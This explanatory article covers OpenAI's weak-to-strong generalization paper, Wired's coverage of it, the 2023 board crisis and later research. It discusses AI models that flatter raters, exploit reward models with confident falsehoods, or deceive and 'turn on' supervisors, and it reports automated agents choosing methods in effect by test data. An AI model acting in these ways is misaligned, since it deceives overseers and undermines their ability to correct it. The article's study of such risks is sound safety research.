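# Wired's December 2023 article on OpenAI's Superalignment team and weak-to-strong generalization

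## What Wired reported, and when

On 14 December 2023, the technology magazine Wired published *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever Has a Plan for Keeping Super-Intelligent AI in Check*, a news article by Will Knight. It covered *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a research paper by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2023) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the same day. This was the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Knight reported that the team had found a way for a weaker AI model to guide a stronger one without reducing the stronger model's abilities all the way to the weaker model's level.

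Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model, meaning an AI system so much more capable than people that they cannot reliably judge its work. So the researchers simulated human supervision of such a model by having a small model supervise a large one. Using a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, they brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

Knight spoke to three of the team's researchers, Burns, Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and to people outside OpenAI. The company declined to make Sutskever available, although the article's headline suggests an interview with him. BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* also reported that he was unavailable. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, one of its founders and a co-leader of the team. Four weeks earlier, he had helped to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and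 then helped to bring him back.

### Why human feedback might stop working

The worry behind the paper starts from how companies trained chatbots in 2023. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer feeds a model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts it to predict what comes next. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else, but it is not yet an assistant. Burns and colleagues note that the pretrained GPT-4 produced fluent text but did not readily follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want.

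The relevant kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices, then uses it to score the chatbot's answers and reinforces those that score well.

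All of this depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A rater could not tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly. A developer could still collect ratings and train a reward model on them, but nobody knows how that model would behave on work the raters did not understand.

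Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, described a subtler version of the problem in a podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Raters rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them. RLHF therefore trains a model to tell people what they already believe, which may differ from the model's own best estimate. This does little harm when a chatbot knows less than its raters, but the problem gets worse as the model improves.

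### The July 2023 announcement

Leike and Sutskever had set out the team's purpose on 5 July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. They wrote that superintelligence, their word for AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade, and that OpenAI had no solution for steering it. The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They added in a footnote that success would require convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety that the team had solved the problem.

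That put the deadline in mid-2027. Leike told Filan that after two years the team should know which techniques would work, and after three it should have mostly finished the AI system that was to do the rest of the research. He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. In September 2026, about ten months before the deadline, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was still warning that "we cannot assume it [AI] adheres to human principles by default" (Fortune, 2026).

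OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. The amount was fixed as of July 2023 and would not grow with the company. Leike told Filan that the total included both the machines OpenAI could already use and those it had on order, and he thought the 20% might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. The team had about 20 people. Whether it ever got the computing power was disputed in 2024.

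The team planned to build what the announcement describes as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run a great many copies of it, and have them work out how to align their more capable successors. Human researchers would only have to align the first such system well enough to trust its work. Leike expected AI to take over alignment research task by task until it did 99% or more of it.

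Filan pressed him on what would be left for a system that does alignment research to solve if the team could already align it. Such a system has to be clever and inventive and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, which already sounds dangerous.

Leike replied that nobody could know in advance which skills would emerge first. He also thought the team could divide the research into small jobs, such as reading a paper and proposing the next experiment, so that no system would need long-term goals of its own. The team could make its automated researcher weaker than it might have been, because the system would never have to compete for customers. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires some view of the whole project. Leike proposed writing the broader aim into the system's instructions without training it to pursue that aim over years. This answer is reasonable for a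 cautious assistant but less convincing for a system that is supposed to do nearly all the work. Leike said that aligning a real superintelligence would probably need methods quite unlike those of 2023, and that he did not know what they would look like.

The December paper concerns the first half of this plan, aligning the automated researcher. OpenAI listed two ways to train a system on work that people struggle to judge. One was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work. The other was generalization, in which people supervise only the work they can judge and the researchers try to control how the model applies that training to the rest.

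Leike gave Filan two examples of how unpredictable generalization is. OpenAI had fine-tuned an earlier model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions written almost entirely in English, and it followed them in other languages too. But when the company trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes, users could get around the refusals by asking it to play a role. Leike did not know why instruction-following had generalized to other languages while refusal had not generalized to role-play.

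In an appendix, Burns and colleagues adopt Leike and Sutskever's plan and explain where their own work fits. The plan is for developers to first get a model capable of automating alignment research, align it with the best methods they have, check the result, and then use it to help align far more capable systems. Weak-to-strong generalization is a candidate method for aligning the first model, alongside RLHF, scalable oversight and others. The "plan" in Wired's headline could therefore mean the technique Knight described, which is one possible tool for one step, or the much larger plan Sutskever had endorsed, which depended on a model that did not exist.

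### The board crisis

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Sutskever was a member of the board and had prepared much of the case for firing him.

Sutskever gave his own account in a deposition on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Sutskever testified that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed and had been considering it for at least a year. He got most of his screenshots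 from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back in his job five days after the firing, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Sutskever had changed sides by then. In a 20 November post reprinted by Fortune (2024), he said he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He lost his board seat but stayed at the company, at least officially.

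### Whose plan it was

Wired's headline names only Sutskever and describes him, in the present tense, as having a plan. Five months later, people familiar with the team's work told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, 23 November. Kahn also reported that Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return. If these accounts are right, Sutskever had been off the project for three weeks when Wired's article appeared.

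Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company, but public evidence from December 2023 supports their account. Gizmodo reported in *Ilya Sutskever's Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI* that Sutskever had said nothing publicly about the paper and had only reposted others' posts. Leike thanked him for "stoking the fires" and thanked other colleagues for moving the work forward every day. Gizmodo raised the possibility that Sutskever had started the project but had not been there to finish it.

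Gizmodo also called him a lead author, which the byline does not support. Burns and colleagues mark ten of the paper's twelve authors as primary, all except Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), lists Leike as an author and Sutskever as a contributor.

Others also contributed to the larger plan. In August 2022, almost a year before the team existed, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that AI systems could "take over more and more of our alignment work", a passage the Inquirer quoted in *Superintelligence OpenAI team launched*. Training AI to do alignment research was already one of the three pillars of Leike's earlier team, most of which moved to Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

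Sutskever's claim is stronger on the paper's narrower question. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that he had once hoped to avoid relying on a model's behaviour outside the kinds of task it was trained on, because researchers understood it so poorly. The new question was what they could do if they did understand it, and Sutskever had "been raising this question a lot". Burns was leading the work, and his group was already sorting problems into easy and hard ones by whether a small model got them right, then trying to make a large model do well on both. This was similar to the published experiment. Sutskever had also discussed a related idea in public, telling Time that human babies and their parents were a precedent for a less intelligent being getting a far more intelligent one to act in its interests.

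Sutskever probably deserves credit for pushing the question, but little for the work of the final weeks. Knight's text is more careful than its headline. Knight described Sutskever as a co-leader and coauthor, reported that OpenAI would not make him available, and noted that his future at the company looked uncertain. Aschenbrenner told Knight that the team was grateful to Sutskever and credited him with driving the project.

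### What the researchers said

Aschenbrenner, the most urgent of the three, told Knight that artificial general intelligence was approaching fast, that superhuman models would follow and could be very dangerous, and that nobody yet had the methods to control them. Burns stressed that people would need a very high degree of trust in any such method before they relied on it.

Izmailov's comparison was a sixth-grader who knows less mathematics than a college math major but can still get across what he or she wants done. This is close to the paper's own reasoning. Burns and colleagues expect the strong model to have the ability already, from pretraining, and want the weak model's labels to draw it out rather than teach the strong model anything new. MIT Technology Review's version, which BGR repeated, had a third-grader teaching a twelfth-grader how to do a task. That makes the result sound more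 surprising than it is, since the twelfth-grader here more or less knows how to do the task and has to work out which task is wanted.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, welcomed OpenAI's work on the problem and said it would take many years of dedicated effort. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was less enthusiastic, and told Knight that existing training methods had not made even current models behave reliably.

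Knight also reported that OpenAI was looking for help. On the day the paper was released, the company announced $10 million in grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Weak-to-strong generalization was first on the list of topics, followed by interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and scalable oversight. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. Aschenbrenner wrote on his site For Our Posterity, in a post also titled *Superalignment Fast Grants*, that he was excited to have made the programme happen. He gave applicants until 18 February 2024.

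## The experiment: a weak model trains a stronger one

The experiment behind Wired's article uses two pretrained models and a set of questions whose answers the researchers already know. The smaller model is the weak supervisor, which stands in for humans, and the larger one is the strong student. Burns and colleagues took both from a series of models that OpenAI had built with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, but at very different sizes. Pretraining the smallest supervisor took about a ten-millionth of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4, and the largest supervisor took about a tenth.

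### How the experiment works

One of the tasks uses simple science questions. The model receives a question together with a proposed answer and has to judge whether the answer is right. The experiment runs in four steps:

1. The researchers split the training questions in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half, using the correct labels. It ends up better than guessing but still makes many mistakes.
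2. The small model labels the second half. Each label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the proposed answer is right.
3. The researchers fine-tune the large model on the second half, using only the small model's labels.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of how well the large model can do the task at all.

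They then score all three models on test questions that none of them saw in training.

In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns said he had conflicting intuitions about step 3. The training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's labels, errors included, so the large model could easily end up no better than the small one. But flawed labels might also be enough to draw out what the large model already knows.

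The researchers repeatedly checked their results against the correct answers while developing their methods, so the methods could have ended up suiting only those tests. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Performance gap recovered

The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

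The three terms are the test scores of the strong student, the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

To take invented numbers, suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a gap of 30 percentage points. A student that scores 75% has closed 15 of those 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0.1 would mean a score of 63%, barely better than the supervisor, and a PGR of 0.8 would mean 84%. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor, so a score of 57% would give a PGR of −0.1.

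PGR doesn't measure the size of the original gap. A PGR of 50% means a gain of 15 points if the gap was 30 points, but 2 points if the gap was 4.

### Results in the three settings

The 2023 results were best on language tasks. The team took 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned them into yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. When GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, with no special method, it typically recovered about half of the gap. PGR was above 20% even when the weakest supervisors were paired with far larger students. It rose with supervisor size and also with student size, which is encouraging for a method meant for very strong students.

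In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. The researchers gave the models puzzles from the website Lichess as lists of the moves leading up to a position, and the models had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then supplied moves for another 50,000, from which the student learned. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

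The third setting was reward modelling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict raters' preferences. The team used OpenAI's data from training ChatGPT's reward models, and the "correct" label was the human rater's choice. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The gap was also narrow, since the 2024 conference version of the paper plots these accuracies on a scale from 60% to 72%. Recovering 10% of it therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

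Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how companies align chatbots, and Burns told his audience that it was arguably the setting the team cared about most. The researchers measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not use them to train a chatbot. From the weak results, they concluded in December 2023 that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the 2024 version.

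### What the large model could do without the labels

Someone at Burns's talk asked whether GPT-4 would have done better if the team had ignored the weak labels. The question matters because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with how well the large model would have done given only a written instruction.

Burns replied that plain instructions were competitive for the very largest models and much worse for smaller ones. The researchers tested this on seven of the language tasks. Most sizes of model had poor accuracy with only an instruction, or with an instruction and five correctly labelled examples, but accuracy improved drastically for the largest. With five correct examples, the largest models came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor instead, the largest students did about as well as students fine-tuned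 on weak labels in the ordinary way, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss, the team's most successful remedy, still generally beat prompting with weak labels.

In chess, some students fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. OpenAI had included games by fairly strong players in the pretraining data, so the large models could already play.

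The language results therefore look a little less impressive for GPT-4 than the PGR figures suggest, because some of the ability the weak labels drew out was also easy to get with an instruction. This caveat applies less to the mid-sized students, which could not do the tasks from an instruction alone.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

The student falls short partly because it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If it had unlimited data and fitted the weak labels perfectly, it would copy the supervisor exactly and its PGR would be zero. It avoids this only because it trains briefly on limited data.

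Burns and colleagues found that students gave the same answer as their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so the students must have been copying some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modelling test often rose at first and then fell as training continued, because it was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples after seeing them repeatedly, since the decline began well before the student had gone through the data once.

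Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it is given. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to learn the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data.

To test the effect of stopping training before the decline, the team checked the student against correct labels throughout training and kept the version that scored best. On language tasks, this version's PGR was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than that of the version that best matched the weak labels on held-out questions. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points.

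The researchers call this cheating and do not count it as a valid method. The experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which nobody can supply correct labels, so a developer could not tell when the student had reached its best point. A developer who did have correct labels could simply train on them. The gains show how much overfitting reduces the student's performance, but the developer still needs another way to avoid it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also concludes that the strong model should not train too long on weak labels.

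### The confidence loss

The team's most successful remedy makes it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor. In training, a loss is a penalty that the process tries to make as small as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label, even when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a second term, which penalises the student for being unsure of its own answer:

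L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's answer rounded to yes or no. It equals 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much the second term counts.

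The researchers reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half came out as yes, because yes was the correct answer for half of the examples in their datasets. They started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns only from the weak labels at first, and its own answers begin to count after it has had some time to learn the task.

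The two terms combine into a single target for the student, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor puts the chance of yes at 30% and the student puts it at 80%, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more sure of it. This happens even if the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, so the method can help only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

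This seems to have been the case on the language tasks. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the invented example with a 30-point gap, accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 84%. The paper's introduction also reports nearly 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, where ordinary fine-tuning had recovered about half the gap. According to OpenAI's post about the paper, the resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

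The confidence loss also reduced overfitting, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. When students were much larger than their supervisors, the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training shrank from 15 points to about 5. In a handful of cases, the student agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it had trained on.

The method had known limits in 2023. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, and Burns said it produced large improvements on about three quarters of the language tasks. To set the threshold, the developer must know or estimate how many answers should be yes, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The method also did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

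Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to keep the student from copying the supervisor's errors, including several standard techniques for limiting how closely a model fits its training data, but most did not help. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most sure of helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, later repeated the language experiments with openly available models. Of the changes it tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

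### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

Large differences in model size were the problem in chess, so the team used bootstrapping. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. The researchers used two intermediate sizes, so each chain had three rounds of training, each with 50,000 new puzzles. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off as before.

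This was a small test of the step-by-step approach in Leike and Sutskever's July plan. Bootstrapping worked in chess, but in preliminary experiments it brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. According to the researchers, many small steps help only if small steps recover more of the gap than large ones. This was true in chess, but on reward modelling, students recovered about as little from a supervisor close to their own size as from a much smaller one, so breaking the gap into steps didn't help.

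For reward modelling, the researchers tried generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, with good and bad answers mixed together and the human ratings removed. They aimed to make the model more familiar with this kind of material, so that training on the weak labels would draw out more of its ability. The extra step also improved the strong ceiling, so they gave the ceiling model the same training before comparing it with the student. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

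Adding the invalid early stopping brought it to between 30% and 40%, comparable with the chess and language results. Early stopping requires the correct labels, and without them reward modelling remained the weakest of the three settings. The gain from generative fine-tuning may also be somewhat inflated, because people or stronger models had written some of the answers in the conversations, and the student could have learned from them what a good answer looks like.

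### Checking Wired's account

Knight named GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as the supervisor, but the team used a model of about the same ability from the GPT-4 series. According to a footnote in the paper, this series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The error is small, and Burns made it himself in his talk, where he spoke of supervising GPT-4 with GPT-2 before correcting this to "GPT 2 level model".

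Wired's description of the result is more misleading. According to the article, GPT-4 became similar to the weaker model when it learned from that model in the ordinary way, and the team's methods were needed to prevent this. That is roughly what happened in reward modelling, and in chess with the smallest supervisors. But on language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning already left GPT-4 about halfway between its supervisor and its ceiling. Burns and colleagues present this as their first main finding, and it is what they mean by weak-to-strong generalization. The confidence loss then improved on that result.

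MIT Technology Review, as quoted by BGR, correctly reported that the student beat its supervisor on language tasks, but said that it performed "20% to 70% better than GPT-2". The paper's text contains no such figure. The figure also cannot be a gain in accuracy over a supervisor like the one in Burns's talk, which scored a little over 60%, because a score 70% better than that would be above 100%. The numbers were probably the shares of the performance gap that the student recovered.

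## Does the experiment tell us about superhuman AI?

The experiment bears on superhuman models only by analogy, and the argument from GPT-4 to superhuman AI needs four premises:

1. People will stand to superhuman models roughly as the small models stood to the large ones.
2. A superhuman model will already know how to do what people want, so their supervision only has to draw that ability out.
3. The model can safely overrule its supervisors when they are wrong.
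4. A method that makes a model's answers more accurate will also make its behaviour safe.

Burns and colleagues discuss most of these points and list several further assumptions, though they do not set the argument out this way. They call their methods "proofs-of-concept" and do not recommend deploying them.

### Are small models a good stand-in for people?

A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If developers then train it on human judgements, it may learn to answer as a human rater would instead of giving the better answers it is capable of. In the experiment, GPT-4's pretraining had not taught it to predict the answers of a small language model. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that it may have been unusually easy for their student models to avoid copying the supervisor.

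They also tested what happens when the student can easily copy the supervisor. They added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in words such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", so the student could match the weak labels just by reading them. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a superhuman model would not normally be shown the rater's opinion. But a model that can guess that opinion is in a similar position, and the better it guesses, the less the main results apply to it.

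The kind of mistake matters as well. In another test, the researchers flipped some correct labels until the full set was only as accurate as the small model's labels. They flipped labels at random in one version, and in others they flipped those of the longest questions or of the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly between versions, even though the error rate was the same. Random mistakes did little harm because the student could not predict them and learned the correct pattern instead.

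Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related point when the paper came out, in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #43* (2023). Yudkowsky thought the main result was obvious. If the supervisor mislabels 30% of questions completely at random, a student that learns the pattern will give the right label about a 70% chance on every question. If the student always gives the likelier answer, it will always be right.

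Yudkowsky is correct about random mistakes, but the small model's mistakes followed patterns, and the student models learned some of them. People's mistakes follow patterns too. Raters who prefer answers that sound true to them, as Leike described, will make the same mistake repeatedly, and a capable model can learn to predict it. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check in which third-graders would supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results looked similar.

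### Does the strong model already know the answer?

GPT-4 had probably seen human answers to many of the test questions, or very similar ones, during pretraining. A superhuman model might not learn its most important abilities this way, because no human could have written the answers down. It might learn them through trial and error instead, and Burns and colleagues expect that such abilities would be harder to draw out with weak labels.

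They checked this with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The researchers had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs, then used those labels to train a simple classifier on top of each DINO model. They tested these classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
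|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although neither had seen category labels in pretraining. This is the paper's best evidence that weak supervision can draw out an ability the model never saw anyone demonstrate. But the task is a long way from superhuman work, since people are good at recognising objects in photographs. The stronger student also finished more than ten points below its ceiling.

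A test on the language tasks supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, to identify correct answers. On the untuned strong model, the probe was right 72% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. But the researchers needed correct labels to train the probe.

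Theorists have since tried to work out what pretraining contributes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified model in which learning a task means finding one correct direction, v*, in a space with a huge number of dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction gets essentially nowhere with the amount of data they allow, even if the labels are correct. Pretraining lets the student start close to v*. In that region, they prove that

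⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μr² − φr

Here w is the student's current direction, r is its distance from v*, and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on the weak labels, which training follows downhill. The left side is positive when training moves the student towards v*. On the right, μ is the strength of the pull towards the correct answer and φ is a limit on the supervisor's systematic bias.

The right side is positive whenever r is greater than φ/μ, so training on weak labels keeps moving the student closer until it is about φ/μ away. After that, the bias can stop further progress. Halving the bias would halve that distance, but more training on the same labels might not help.

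Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of two openly available language model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different stages of pretraining. Students from the early stages failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible result for small, two-layer reward models. Their student starts with information about roughly where the relevant feature lies, but not which feature it is. They prove that weak labels are enough to find it, though the supervisor's error partly limits the accuracy, and that the student largely keeps its other abilities after training. Both papers assume that pretraining has supplied the useful knowledge. They explain why the premise holds when it does, but a superhuman model could still lack a concept of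 honesty or safety, or have one that differs from what people mean by those words.

A student can also beat its teacher without knowing anything extra. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a September 2026 paper, analyses linear regression with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and learns by the same rule. The student can keep more of the teacher's signal than of its noise, or the reverse, depending on how many examples the teacher labels. Beating the teacher is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that training has drawn out hidden knowledge.

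### When the student overrules its teacher

Wired raised the worry that the confidence loss could leave a stronger model free to ignore the guidance that keeps it safe. Burns told Knight that a very high degree of trust is needed, which accepts the worry more than it answers it.

The confidence loss treats every disagreement between the rater and the model the same way. If a rater marks an answer as dangerous and the model confidently predicts that it is harmless, the loss pushes the model towards its own prediction, just as it would on a science question. In the experiment, the researchers could look up the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman model often couldn't, and the method is meant for those cases.

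Burns and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that a pretrained model will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceiving anyone before fine-tuning starts. They say this assumption may well be false and that researchers should test it. If it is false, a model's confident disagreement might reflect its goals rather than its knowledge.

Leike acknowledged in a follow-up post, which Mowshowitz quotes, that using the method on work nobody can check involves a "leap of faith on generalization". He expected superhuman models to recognise when people were taking that leap, which made it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He proposed testing a model's claims against one another in many different ways. A lying model could still pass, but only by keeping an enormous number of answers consistent.

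Mowshowitz doubted that training would get that far. He thought a model could learn the idea of truth from a varied set of questions if people were sure of all the answers. But if even a few answers were wrong, he expected the model to learn something slightly different, such as what the graders believe, and to drift further from the truth as the questions became harder. OpenAI's results count against the strongest version of this view, since students were often more accurate than the error-filled labels they were trained on. But the students also copied some of the errors and did worst when copying was easiest, which supports a milder version.

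### From accurate answers to safe behaviour

The reward modelling tests did not include training a chatbot against the reward model, which is the step that matters most for the chatbot's behaviour. That training is a search for high-scoring answers, and it will find answers that score well by mistake as readily as answers that deserve to. A reward model could predict 95% of human preferences correctly and still overrate confident falsehoods, and the chatbot would then learn to produce them. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether their reward models would withstand such a search.

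An average score also doesn't show where the errors fall. If 1% of test questions concern dangerous requests, a model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point. In the team's chess experiments, models fine-tuned on easy puzzles, this time with correct moves, improved on average across the test set. But on hard puzzles they did about the same as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. This matters for a plan in which people supervise the easy work, because the plan depends on how models then handle harder work.

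Stuart Russell's objection in Wired is also relevant. If training has not made today's models behave reliably, even though people can still check much of what they do, a partial gain in accuracy from a weaker supervisor is a modest step. But his point applies to every training method in use, so it gives no reason to think this one in particular will fail.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the harsher charge of "safety-washing", which means presenting work as a greater contribution to safety than it is. There is some basis for this suspicion, because PGR measures how much ability a developer gets out of a model, and a company would want more ability from cheap labels whether or not this made the model safer. Burns and colleagues also counted usefulness with existing models as an advantage of their approach. But they reported the poor reward modelling results, described how their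 experiment differs from the real problem and said that none of their methods worked everywhere. This makes the charge hard to sustain against the paper itself, though it is stronger against anyone who presented the paper as a plan for controlling superintelligence.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returned to the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, this time with AI agents doing the research. Two of the five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the OpenAI paper. The experiment used two small open models from the Qwen family, one with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, much like the reward modelling task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst.

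Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

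Many of the agents' methods relied heavily on what the strong model had already learned. One method, which scored 0.93, first searched the strong model's internal activity, without labels, for a pattern that separated better answers from worse ones. It then used the weak labels to decide which side of the pattern corresponded to better answers and to choose what to train on. This is good evidence for the premise that the strong model has already learned the task, at least for chat preferences.

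Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrected the weak labels before training on them. It used the untuned student to estimate which answer was better, with prompts in several wordings and both answer orders, and estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on similar examples. It then combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor's label is B and its labels are right 70% of the time. The corrected chance for A is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so the label changes to A. If the student's estimate were 52%, the corrected chance would be about 32%, and the label would stay B.

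The score of 0.97 is much weaker evidence about superhuman AI than it appears. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their PGR each time, which the scoring system calculates from the correct labels. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such score to guide them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect using the test data to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues had called it cheating to use correct labels even to decide when to stop training.

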